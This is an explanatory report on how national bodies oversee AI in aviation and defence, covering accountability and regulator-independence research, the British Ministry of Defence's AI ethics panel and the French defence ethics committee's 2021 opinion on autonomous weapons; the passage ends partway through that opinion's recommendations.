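# National Oversight Bodies for AI in Aviation and Defence

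## What oversight bodies do and how to judge them

Governments supervise artificial intelligence in aircraft and armed forces through committees, boards, regulators, ministry offices and auditors. An oversight body is a person or group whose job is to examine the decisions of others who build, buy or use a system. The powers of these bodies range from grounding a fleet of airliners to writing to a minister, who may not reply. The systems they examine are often safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people or destroy property. General AI law largely leaves out both aviation and defence, so these specialised bodies do most of the oversight.

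A system that warns pilots of other aircraft might use cameras and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match labelled examples. When the network detects an aircraft, the pilot gets a warning and decides whether to turn. No engineer wrote a rule for recognising a glider, so reviewers have no such rule to check. How the network handles a white glider against bright cloud depends largely on what the training images contained. Testing is of limited help because the failure that matters is rare. If a regulator tolerates one fatal miss per ten million flight hours, it would want thirty million hours without one, because n hours without a fatal miss show only that the rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft each flying three thousand hours a year would need ten years to collect those hours.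 If the manufacturer retrains the network in year four, the count strictly speaking starts again, since the earlier hours belong to a different network.

Some military software proposes targets. It combines drone footage, intercepted signals and older intelligence, and gives an operator a ranked list of people or buildings to accept or reject one by one. Because a person decides, this is not an autonomous weapon system (a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action), though an operator with half a minute per entry may do little more than approve the list. The data change during the war, because an enemy who works out that a certain kind of truck attracts strikes will stop driving it. The software may change too, as the supplier can send out a new version within weeks. Mistakes are also harder to find than in civil flying, where a mid-air collision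 leaves wreckage and leads to a public inquiry. A strike on the wrong house may be recorded as a success. The error rate is probably secret, and sometimes the software's existence is too, so anyone who wants to check needs a security clearance and the cooperation of the organisation being examined.

### Five functions

A single inspection before first use would miss much of this, and states spread the work over five functions.

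Advisory bodies, such as an ethics committee that gives opinions on what a ministry should build or buy, get involved earliest. They can persuade but cannot block or order anything. Their advantage is that they can give advice before anyone has spent much money or staked a career on a system.

Approval before use gives a body the legal or administrative power to stop a system from being used until the body agrees to it. A board of senior officials that must sign off an autonomous weapon before fielding has this power. Lawyers working in defence also carry out weapons reviews, which check whether a state can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to conduct these reviews.

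To a manufacturer, certification feels much like approval, since without it the aircraft may not fly. The question is narrower, though. A regulator makes a formal finding that a product or organisation meets set requirements, and it has no business refusing a compliant product because it dislikes the purpose. (In aviation the regulator hands some of these checks to the manufacturer's own staff, an arrangement called delegation.)

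Offices within a ministry or an armed service carry out internal supervision. Their staff write procedures, track which systems are in use and follow those systems through updates. Defence ministries call the principles and procedures behind this work "responsible AI". Internal supervisors usually see more than anyone else, but they answer to the same hierarchy as the people they supervise.

Auditors, parliamentary committees and accident investigators work from outside and mostly after the fact. They can ask why a system failed and why the advisers, approvers, certifiers and supervisors did not catch the problem. One organisation can hold several of these functions, as an aviation regulator does when it certifies a design and later inspects the airlines that fly it. The drawback is that an official who approved a system is a poor choice to investigate it later.

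### What counts as accountability

Whether any of this holds anyone accountable depends on how accountability is defined. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, likens the concept to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposes a narrow definition instead. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

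The definition requires a particular forum that can question the actor, so a ministry does not become accountable just by publishing its AI principles. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general, arguing that open records can inform a forum but do not create one. He also agrees with scholars who consider possible consequences essential, though others think reporting and debate are enough. Without that possibility, he argues, an actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude the many ombudsmen who cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The consequences he has in mind include fines, vetoes and bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, usually cannot enforce its recommendations and relies on parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency.

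Bovens treats accountability as retrospective. He classes early input from interested parties as consultation and participation, though he concedes that the line can be thin in practice. He was writing about the European Union, but his distinction seems to apply directly to defence ethics committees. A ministry that has only an advisory committee may receive excellent advice, but it becomes accountable only when it must explain to somebody what it did with that advice and can face consequences for its answer.

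### Formal and actual independence

An oversight body that depends on the organisation it oversees is unlikely to question it closely. Researchers who study regulatory agencies therefore distinguish formal independence, which rests on written rules about appointment, dismissal, budget and instructions, from de facto independence, which is how far a body makes its decisions without pressure in practice.

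The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built an index of the formal kind. As Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe it, the index covers four matters:

- the head and board: length of term, who appoints them, whether anyone can dismiss them, whether the term is renewable, and what other offices they may hold
- relations with elected politicians: whether the law states the agency's independence, what it must report, and who can overturn its decisions
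- money and organisation: where the budget comes from, and who controls staffing and internal structure
- powers: whether the agency can make rules, monitor and punish

The median regulator scored below 0.3 for independence in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. Independence also varies by sector. Gilardi (2005) found utility regulators about twice as independent as those in social regulation, which includes food safety, medicines and the environment. One explanation is that a government opening a monopoly to competition must convince private investors that politicians will not rig the rules. Aviation safety was not among his seven sectors. It seems more like medicines than telecoms, so its regulators might have weaker formal independence, but that is a guess.

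Do the written rules work? Martino Maggetti compared formal independence with actual independence from politicians for sixteen European regulators, and the fitted line was

actual = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal

with a standard error of 0.43 on the slope. Formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation. Sweden's finance regulator looked independent on paper and much less so in practice, while Germany's showed the reverse. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the actual kind.

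Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found by contrast that formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence, alongside the rule of law and the number of political actors whose consent a government needs. They collected the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in Western Europe and measured actual independence using two signs of political interference: how often a new chief arrived within six months of a change of government, and how quickly chiefs turned over. They put both on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the result from one, so that a higher score on their measure means more independence.

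The two results conflict less than they seem to. An estimate from sixteen cases with such a large standard error is compatible with no relationship and with a one-for-one relationship. A rule can also help on average without guaranteeing anything in a single agency. Hanretty and Koop's study has a weakness too, because laws on terms and dismissal directly affect how long chiefs stay, though they reply that only a few items in their formal index concern this. It seems safest to say that the rules help, but that one should still look at the practice.

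Besides pressure from politicians, regulators face the risk of regulatory capture, which is a drift towards the interests of those they regulate. Gilardi and Maggetti associate the idea with the economist George Stigler. They found no systematic capture in their evidence, and suggest that the two pressures offset each other because an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters". This is some reassurance in telecoms but much less in defence, where the ministry that appoints the overseers also buys and operates the system, so both pressures come from the same source.

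None of these studies covers aircraft safety or defence. *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, 2025), written for the OECD, covers 149 economic regulators in 42 countries. The OECD reports that average independence in its mostly wealthy member countries moved from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 6. Air transport scored lowest of the five sectors, at 3.70, but that score is for economic regulation, not aircraft certification.

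### Designing an ethics board

Ethics boards have no comparable index. The nearest thing is *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), in which Schuett, Reuel and Carlier list design options for companies, both laboratories such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and large firms such as Microsoft and Google. They define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They reason from a handful of cases, do not measure outcomes, and say that most choices depend on context.

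The choices in designing an AI company's oversight board can be sorted under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. Responsibilities might include advising the directors, overseeing the release of models, assessing risks, interpreting the company's principles or protecting whistleblowers. Legal structure is mainly a choice between a team of employees and a separate entity under contract. Employees learn more, but management can disband their team. A separate entity is more independent, but has to rely on public information and whatever the company chooses to share. Some of the most routine choices matter most. If the quorum or the required majority is too high, the board tends not to act, and a board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency.

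State oversight bodies can have stronger legal powers than company boards, but secrecy can weaken their informal influence. If a board's powers rest on a contract, the worst legal result for a company that defies it is liability for breach, whereas a statute can make an uncertified flight illegal. *How to design an AI ethics board* lists informal ways to exert influence when a board has no binding powers, such as members publishing their view or resigning in protest, or employees signing an open letter. Most of these depend on publicity, and a member of a defence panel who resigns may be unable to say which project prompted it.

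### Five questions to ask of any oversight body

Research on regulators and on boards leads to the same few facts worth looking up about an oversight body, whether it certifies autopilots or advises on drones.

1. Who appoints and dismisses its members? In a survey of 48 economic regulators for the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), the executive appointed most heads, and only eight regulators used a search committee. The OECD's analysts regard nomination, more than formal appointment, as the crucial moment. Renewal deserves as much attention as dismissal. By far the largest group of political replacements that Hanretty and Koop found were simple refusals to reappoint, as in Portugal, where the head of the competition authority had quarrelled with ministers over action against former state utilities. Where members come from and go next matters too: over half of the regulators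 in the survey, the OECD reports, put no limits on professional staff moving to or from industry.

2. What must the people it oversees show it? Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, delay it or hide the important part in a long document. Law alone does not cure this. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study with a body that supports state auditors, names limited access to information among the constraints on a significant share of audit offices, even though the law often guarantees their independence. For a system that learns from data, the useful papers would be the training data, the test results and a record of every change. Reading them takes skilled staff, and so a budget that the overseen organisation cannot quietly cut.

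3. What can it stop, and when? A power to refuse first use is worth less if the next update needs no consent. It also matters who can override a refusal. One device that Schuett and colleagues suggest is to let a company's directors overrule the ethics board only with the same voting majority that the board itself reached.

4. Does anyone publish its findings? Publication brings in other forums, which is how an auditor without powers of enforcement gets results. It also protects the body. OECD/IDI found that trust in an audit office raises the political price of interfering with it, and that attempts to weaken an office often begin with attacks on its credibility. A committee whose every opinion is secret has no public reputation to fall back on.

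5. What follows if the organisation ignores it? Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of its eleven members resigned. Later that year Axon set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

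## The British defence ministry's AI ethics panel

Britain's Ministry of Defence takes advice on AI from an ethics panel of about fifteen people, made up of its own officials and officers, academics, business people and one campaigner. The panel grew out of the ministry's work with a civilian government unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes the panel as one of three pieces of work that came out of the unit's research, along with a set of ethical principles for the ministry. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) contains the minutes of the first meeting, on 1 March 2021, at which Stephen Lovegrove, then the ministry's most senior civil servant, told members that he wanted a permanent source of scrutiny.

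### Terms of reference

Under the Ministry of Defence's terms of reference, the panel provides "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on the principles, policies and frameworks for ethical AI in defence. It cannot take decisions and is not one of the ministry's formal boards. The terms do not give members the right to demand papers, and they do not require the ministry to respond to advice or explain why it rejected any.

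The permanent secretary, the post that Lovegrove held, chairs the panel, though a deputy, the second permanent secretary, has done so most often. The chair convenes the meetings, leads the discussion and is responsible for advice to ministers on AI ethics policy, so the panel's advice normally reaches ministers through the same official who decides when it meets. This is similar to the company board that can meet only at the company's request, although the panel's members may propose topics and its terms allow extra meetings if needed.

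The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team inside the ministry, acts as secretariat. It briefs members, supplies the evidence and keeps the minutes. It also drafted the ethical principles that the panel first had to examine, so the team that wrote the policy chooses what its reviewers read about it. Members get their papers at least 48 hours before a formal meeting. The ministry expects them to spend about two hours per quarter on meetings and to comment occasionally on drafts in between. They may discuss military AI publicly in general terms but may not disclose more of the panel's discussions than the ministry has released.

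An advantage of this design is that officials will probably show a rough draft more readily to a group that cannot stop them than to one that can, and rough drafts are the easiest to change. Most of the panel's members seem to have agreed. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2022) reports that when members discussed the panel's future in July 2022, the broad consensus was to remain a "community of expertise", because this protected their independence and allowed open discussion. Another reason they gave was that, with more formal powers, they would have to declare an interest in companies with which they were associated.

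That second reason is odd, because under the terms of reference members must already disclose conflicts of interest before they take part in any meeting, and the ministry is to publish them. The permanent secretary then decides whether a conflict rules a member out. In May 2024, more than three years after the first meeting, the secretariat was still only promising to contact members and compile a list. The minutes of the next three meetings do not mention this.

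Panel members' other work could create conflicts of interest. At the September 2024 meeting, David Whetham, a panel member and professor at King's College London, presented an AI ethics training tool that his team was making for the ministry. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), the team had won the contract in a competitive tender, and nothing in the minutes suggests impropriety. Military ethics is a small field in Britain, and the ministry might struggle to find enough members if it excluded everyone it had ever paid. That seems a good reason to publish members' interests, which takes little effort and excludes nobody.

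### Members

The membership list that the Ministry of Defence (2024) issued in January of that year has fifteen names on it. Six belong to the ministry: four senior officials, including the chair and the chief scientific adviser, and two lieutenant generals. The other nine come from outside:

- four academics, of whom three work on ethics (Whetham, Peter Lee of Portsmouth and Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford) and one, Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton, directs a research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems
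- three people from industry: Nick Colosimo, an engineer at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, Darrell Jaya-Ratnam of DIEM Analytics, and Tabitha Goldstaub, who founded CognitionX and chaired the government's AI Council
- one person from civil society, Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on weapons and takes its name from the treaty provision on weapons reviews
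- Merel Ekelhof, an exchange officer in the US defence department and a former researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who attends in a personal capacity

Outsiders therefore have a majority, but the panel has no decisions to vote on, and several of the outsiders have ties to the ministry. Taddeo, for example, holds a fellowship from the ministry's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Dapo Akande, who directed the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, belonged to the original panel but is not on the 2024 list. The only person on that list with a legal post is the ministry's own legal adviser, who attends as a supporting official.

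Including both BAE Systems and Article 36 on the panel was a bold choice, and both representatives took an active part. Colosimo, of BAE Systems, attended ten of the first eleven meetings, and Moyes, of Article 36, attended nine. At the first meeting, Colosimo wanted the principles to state how much risk of failure the ministry would accept, weighed against the military need for a system. Moyes thought the draft treated harm too narrowly, and warned the ministry not to assume that lower ethical standards bring a military advantage. But Moyes was the only campaigner on the panel, and when he missed both meetings in the first half of 2024, nobody from civil society attended.

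### What the panel saw

The minutes cover eleven meetings up to December 2025.

| Date | Chair | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Permanent secretary | First draft of the ethical principles |
| 26 March 2021 | A director general, acting | Revised principles; examples of use |
| 7 October 2021 | Second permanent secretary | Putting the principles into practice |
| 5 July 2022 | Second permanent secretary | The published strategy; the panel's future role |
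| 19 April 2023 | A director general | Draft paper on implementation; a method for interpreting the principles |
| 15 September 2023 | Second permanent secretary | Workshops with three AI project teams |
| 25 January 2024 | Second permanent secretary | The House of Lords report; a university project on battlefield triage |
| 24 May 2024 | Second permanent secretary | New internal rules in use; urgent purchases |
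| 26 September 2024 | Second permanent secretary | Training tool; risk assessment toolkit |
| 19 February 2025 | Second permanent secretary | AI agents |
| 3 December 2025 | Chief scientific adviser, standing in | Refresh of AI policy; software that supports targeting |

In March 2021 the secretariat told members that the panel would meet often at first and then quarterly. It met in ten of the twenty quarters from 2021 to 2025, and three of the gaps lasted about nine months or more. If each meeting took two hours, members have met formally for some 22 hours in almost five years, on a subject that ranges from payroll software to targeting. They met most regularly between April 2023 and September 2024, with five meetings in seventeen months. For most of that time a House of Lords committee was investigating AI in weapons or the ministry was dealing with the committee's report. The chair remarked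 in September 2023 that interest in the panel was growing.

The panel's effect is easiest to trace in the principles. Members reviewed the five in the first draft line by line. Taddeo thought the Humanity principle was uncontroversial, since everybody agrees that AI should be humane, and that it distracted from the many other uses the principles had to cover. Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam found it unclear and thought it overlapped with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Akande did not mind the overlap as long as the ministry's standard was never lower than the law's. Several members also objected that the Accountability principle combined two ideas, and Taddeo and Ekelhof wanted a separate principle for human control.

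Officials produced a revised draft within four weeks. It referred to military necessity, as Ekelhof had asked, but members questioned whether the phrase would cause confusion, since it already has a meaning in the law of war. Human control was still part of the second principle, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes of 26 March. Members then sent written comments, and at the October meeting the secretariat reported that these had led to "minor wording changes", according to the ministry's minutes. The ministry published five principles in June 2022, the same number as in the first draft. By then, the Humanity principle had become Human-Centricity.

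Officials consulted over 120 people from more than 80 organisations and drafted the principles before the panel existed. The panel's members then improved the wording and left the structure mostly unchanged. That looks like useful editing, but the ministry claims more, describing the panel's expertise as having "underpinned" the development of the principles. The redacted passages might change this assessment.

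Putting the principles into practice took much longer. The ministry's chairs and officials said in October 2021, July 2022 and again in April 2023 that work must now turn to implementation. Members saw a draft paper on implementation at the April 2023 meeting, but the ministry has redacted its title, its contents and most of the comments in the minutes. In one unredacted remark, Moyes said there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction", though he thought concrete cases would help.

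In September the panel heard about workshops that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had held with three AI teams in the ministry, working on surveillance and reconnaissance, on command and control, and on predicting how service personnel might be redeployed. In the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023), the centre's staff reported that the teams took ethical risks seriously and needed more guidance on when to consider them. Panel members were broadly supportive. They added that somebody must keep track of risks when a project passes from its developers to its users, and that checks must cover the companies that supply the software. This was the closest the panel came to examining real systems, though members heard only a summary by officials who had talked to the teams. In the readable parts of the minutes, members never review test results for a particular weapon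 or advise the ministry against using one.

The panel discussed JSP 936, the ministry's internal directive on dependable AI, in May 2024, after the ministry had already issued it to staff. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), officials told members that they now wanted advice on how to apply the directive rather than feedback on its text. Members may have commented on an earlier version in April 2023, since the redacted paper dealt with the same subject, but this is unclear from the minutes. Consultation on the risk assessment toolkit was better timed. Dstl staff were still refining it when they presented it in September 2024, and members could ask who would keep the risk log up to date and where project teams would find the expertise they needed.

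Members gave their most pointed advice on urgent purchases, where the ministry buys equipment quickly for a current operation. Officials asked how the process should change if the equipment contained AI. Members replied that hurried testing makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, that better explanations of how it works might have to make up for this, and that it would be questionable to give up robustness and reliability for speed. Later minutes do not record what the ministry did with this advice. They also do not record what happened to an analysis of the statements in which parts of the armed forces report how they comply with the rules. A policy adviser said in February 2025 that officials intended to present the analysis at the next meeting, but members discussed other business when they met ten months later.

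### The argument over secrecy

For its first three years the panel worked almost entirely out of public view. Its terms of reference provided for minutes that the ministry would not publish but that people could request under freedom of information law. Members wanted more openness from early on, and in October 2021 they asked the ministry to publish their names. The ministry did so the following June, in the policy paper that contained the principles.

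On 27 April 2023, eight days after the panel's fifth meeting, Taddeo appeared before the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee (transcript published as *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked how the panel's members were chosen, whether any of its academics had research money from the ministry, and why he could find nothing about what the panel had said. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* reports that Taddeo called these very good questions that the ministry should address. She said members raised transparency whenever they met. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, points out that Taddeo herself receives research funding from Dstl.

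She also told the peers that a meeting lasted an hour and a half and did not "scratch the surface" of many of the issues. Until then, members had only received drafts and commented on them. She supported the panel as a step in the right direction, but hoped that nobody would consider it sufficient. She also wanted a separate body "with a stick" that could veto or review operations and would be subject to high standards of transparency. One of her reasons was that practitioners who apply the principles alone will be tempted to turn broad principles into simple operational measures, and will miss cases where two principles conflict and have to be weighed against each other.

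Lee had raised a different concern with the panel the week before. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes of April 2023, he thought that any annual report should include dissenting voices, even if it looked less uniform, and that members should not be held accountable for what the department does. Members with a veto can hardly avoid that accountability, because someone who can stop a system shares responsibility when it goes ahead. Having two bodies, one free to criticise and the other able to refuse, would accommodate both views, and this is more or less what Taddeo proposed. She later gave the ministry a paper on such a board, which would set tolerance thresholds according to the size of the risk in each use of AI. Officials said in January 2024 that they were considering it. The board does not appear in the minutes since then.

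The ministry did change its position on publication. In 2023 Drone Wars UK obtained the terms of reference and the minutes of the first five meetings under freedom of information law and put them online. The group complained that progress was slow, that senior officials were leaving subordinates to chair meetings, and that ethical principles are pointless if they never constrain anyone. Whetham had told the panel that the principles could not be seen as obstacles. On 7 September the panel's chair, Paul Lincoln, gave evidence to the Lords committee alongside the minister for defence procurement. Eight days later the panel met and agreed that the ministry would publish its future minutes and work towards a transparency report.

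In a letter to the committee that November, the ministry wrote that it was looking at ways to publish the panel's terms, membership and minutes, and that transparency and challenge were central to its approach. In its December 2023 report, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee wrote, "we have not found this yet to be the case". The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) followed in February, and by the panel's meeting in May the ministry had published the earlier minutes.

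Requests from the panel's own members had produced little more than a list of names. The minutes came out after a campaign group had published most of them and a parliamentary committee had questioned the chair in public. The dates alone can't prove that this pressure was decisive, but it is the most likely explanation.

The published record has gaps. Several of the early minutes have whole passages blacked out. The minutes of March 2021 name the speakers, and show that Moyes found the idea of harm too narrow and Taddeo wanted responsibility separated from accountability. Since September 2023, when the ministry agreed to routine publication, the discussions have appeared as lists of points without names. This may help members speak freely, but it also hides whether an objection came from the arms industry or from its critics. Officials were still considering options for the transparency report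 in January 2024, and it does not appear in the minutes of later meetings. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the senior officers responsible for AI in each part of defence, includes a short description of the panel.

### Defence reform

A reorganisation of the whole ministry then unsettled the panel. Its eleventh meeting, in December 2025, was its first since February, and Tim Dafforn, the chief scientific adviser, chaired it in place of the director general for transformation. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), officials said that the main changes had taken effect but that details were still being worked out, including who would chair the panel in future. A director general ranks below the second permanent secretary, so the panel would move a step down in the hierarchy if the director general for transformation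 became its chair. Lovegrove and four other senior figures from the ministry had attended the first meeting. Dafforn was the only person of comparable rank at the eleventh, and the director general sent a private secretary.

Members asked for more meetings, saying that the ministry should give the panel more time to inform policy if it wanted to engage credibly with these questions. The secretariat agreed to draw up a forward plan. The ministry was also preparing to update its 2022 policy and asked for ideas. One suggestion was to consider the ethical risks of not using AI. Members also wanted people to have real means of disagreeing with a machine's output, and they warned that software used well before a targeting decision can shape that decision without anyone noticing.

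In April 2026 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, announced changes to the ministry's arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. He promised that ministers would still receive independent expert advice where they required it (Pollard, *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms*, 2026). The ethics panel has no formal standing of its own, so the ministry can probably reshape or close it without an announcement. Its civilian counterpart at the Government Digital Service, which first met in March 2026, has an independent chair (Government Digital Service, *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, 2026).

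It is unclear whether the defence panel still exists. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence's web page presented it as active and named the second permanent secretary as chair, which does not match the minutes from December 2025. A few weeks later, Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) reported that the ministry had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". The claim is a single sentence from a group that opposes military AI, and it may describe a change of name or a merger. The article does not list the new group's members or terms, so it is unclear whether Article 36 still has a seat.

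## The French defence ethics committee

France's defence ethics committee began work almost fourteen months before the British panel first met, and it has more formal standing. It has eighteen members, a president from outside the ministry and a mandate in a published order. By the end of 2025 it had written seven formal opinions, all of which the ministry had released. However, the committee is advisory and cannot block a weapon or require the minister to respond.

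Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, announced the committee on 5 April 2019 in the speech that presented her ministry's AI strategy. In her speech at its launch the following January, *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense* (Parly, 2020), she told the members that she expected real freedom of tone and thought. She also said that she did not want to go back over the past or present conduct of French forces, and that the committee's work should look to the future.

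### The founding order

The committee's legal basis is the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), which Parly signed on 17 July. The order places the committee alongside the inspectors general of the armed forces, senior generals who carry out inspections for the minister. Members are to make proposals on ethics, particularly on new military technology and changes in the military profession. They may not consider questions directly linked to the conduct of operations, or court cases that involve the ministry. They could therefore advise on whether French forces should use software that proposes targets, but not on whether a headquarters relied on it too heavily in a particular campaign.

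The minister, the chief of the defence staff, the head of the procurement agency (the Direction générale de l'armement, or DGA) and the secretary-general for administration can each refer a question to the committee. The committee's president can also decide that it will take up a subject on its own initiative. British panel members can only suggest topics to the official who chairs their meetings.

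The eighteen seats are divided as follows:

- a president, who must not be working for the ministry
- a vice-president, who must be a serving inspector general or a general who has left active service
- ten members, of whom the chief of the defence staff proposes four, the head of the DGA two and the secretary-general two
- six members with professional, scientific or academic expertise

The minister appoints all the members for three years and can renew each appointment once. The president picks seven members for a technical section, which elects its own head and prepares the files. The full committee can deliberate only if two-thirds of its members, or twelve people, are present. In theory, the eight members proposed by the ministry's chiefs could prevent a meeting by staying away, though nothing suggests that anyone has tried.

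The committee meets in closed session. Members may see classified information for their work, subject to the usual secrecy rules, and may question anyone whose evidence would help them. They deliver their opinions to the minister, who decides whether to publish them. The order does not require the minister to reply. Its only financial provision covers members' travel costs.

### Members

Bernard Pêcheur has been the committee's president since it began. He is a former section president at the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law and is France's highest administrative court. He ran the central directorate for the civil service from 1989 to 1994 and later chaired another committee that reports on the living and working conditions of soldiers. The vice-president, General Bernard Thorette, headed the army from 2002 to 2006.

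The 2025 edition of the Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du Comité d'éthique de la défense* gives short biographies of the committee's eighteen members. Five are serving officers: a general in charge of higher military education, an armaments engineer, a military lawyer, a doctor, and a fighter pilot who once commanded a drone squadron. Another member, Cathy Thilly-Soussan, advises the head of the DGA's international directorate. Three, including Thorette, are retired senior officers. Five are academics or researchers, in management, history, neurology, geography and information systems. The other four are Pêcheur, two former senior officials of the ministry, one of whom later went into banking, and Nicolas Théry, who chaired the Crédit Mutuel banking group.

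Several of the academics also have links with the ministry. The historian, Walter Bruyère-Ostells, is scientific director of its historical service, and the geographer, Kévin Limonier, runs an observatory of Russian-language cyberspace for the ministry. Catherine Tessier, who seems to have the most direct expertise in autonomous systems, works at ONERA, the state aerospace research centre, where she is responsible for research ethics. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a philosopher, sat on the committee during its first three years, but none of the 2025 biographies mentions philosophy, which is a little odd for an ethics committee.

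No listed member of the French committee represents an arms manufacturer or a group that campaigns on weapons, whereas the British panel has had one representative of each. The French committee may therefore find it easier to agree on a text, but it also has nobody whose job is to object.

### The opinion on autonomous weapons

On the day she launched the committee, Parly asked it for ethical rules on autonomous weapons, with first thoughts by the summer of 2020. In the same speech she repeated that France would never entrust a decision of life or death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond all human control, so the committee was not deciding whether France should have such machines. She asked for the rules because other military powers might build them, and because France needed considered answers to criticism of military AI, especially at European and international level.

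The Comité d'éthique de la défense addressed autonomy in lethal weapon systems in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, dated 29 April 2021. A later opinion also cites it with the date 6 January, so members had perhaps finished it some months before its release. They read the law and the literature, heard officials and experts, and chose to draw up a framework for judging weapons rather than examine them one by one.

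The framework distinguishes two kinds of lethal weapon, known by their French acronyms. A SALA, or fully autonomous lethal weapon, is programmed so that it can change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond the limits set for its use. It can then compute a decision to act without any assessment of the situation by commanders. With a SALIA, or lethal weapon that integrates autonomy, commanders assess the situation and, on their own responsibility, assign the weapon critical tasks, such as identifying and attacking a target, within a limited area and time. A SALIA must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders giving up either their assessment of the situation or their duty to report afterwards.

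Suppose a commander sends a munition to circle over a valley for an hour and destroy any radar there. It detects a radar, classifies it and attacks it without human approval. The munition is a SALIA if its safeguards keep it within the commander's limits on place, time and target. It would become a SALA if its software could extend the search to the next valley or add trucks to the list of targets.

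Under the broader definition of an autonomous weapon system, the munition qualifies in both cases, because it selects and attacks its targets without human help. Two members of the French parliament, Gouttefarde and de Ganay, chose a similar definition in a report of July 2020. France refuses weapons that can rewrite their own mission, which the committee says do not exist yet, but accepts weapons that attack without a human decision on each target.

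The Comité d'éthique de la défense argues that the distinction is one of kind, not degree. It considers words such as "autonomous" and "intelligent" misleading when applied to machines, because a machine does not set its own rules and there are always humans behind its programs. The committee's test is whether a commander has assessed the situation and set the limits. It admits that a commander might occasionally see an advantage in letting a weapon exceed them. It therefore asks for technical or organisational safeguards, including certification, so that the boundary does not depend on good behaviour alone.

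### Four reasons for refusing fully autonomous weapons

The committee's first argument is that a SALA would break the chain of command, in which responsibility runs from the person who gives an order to the person who carries it out. Its second is constitutional. French law recognises a principle that the state must be able to dispose freely of its armed forces, and a weapon that can redefine its mission is not fully at anyone's disposal. Pêcheur told deputies in December 2025 that the Constitutional Council recognised this principle in decisions of 2014 and 2015, which concerned soldiers holding elected office and limits on certain rights (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). Applying the principle to machines is an extension, though it seems a natural one.

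The third argument is that a SALA could not be guaranteed to comply with humanitarian law, which requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep harm proportionate. The committee gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's face. Soldiers do not always resolve this dilemma the same way, so it is unclear what rule a programmer should write. The last argument is that such weapons would contradict the honour, dignity, restraint and humanity on which French soldiers base their service. The committee expects that using them would cause an identity crisis in the forces and perhaps lead citizens to withdraw their support for operations.

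The argument from humanitarian law is less durable than those from command and the constitution. It depends on how well machines perform, and the committee's own later opinion on AI credits the technology with helping forces to tell combatants from civilians. The other two arguments would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They would also appeal to generals, since commanders do not want a weapon that can disobey, and that may be one reason the ministry accepted the conclusion so easily.

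### Conditions for the weapons France accepts

The committee sees military uses for a SALIA. Missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound leave little time to react, and a swarm of small armed drones could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. But operators may not understand the system, responsibility may become diluted, and commanders may resort to force too readily when their soldiers face less danger.

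Most of the opinion's 25 recommendations address such risks. The strictest ones apply during a mission:

- Commanders must set an objective, limits of place and time, and rules of engagement for each mission.
- Only the chain of command may change the objective or cancel the mission, and it must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation.
- One weapon must not be able to give another a mission that goes beyond the original limits.
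- The ministry must define the conditions under which a weapon may learn during a mission and use what it has learned.

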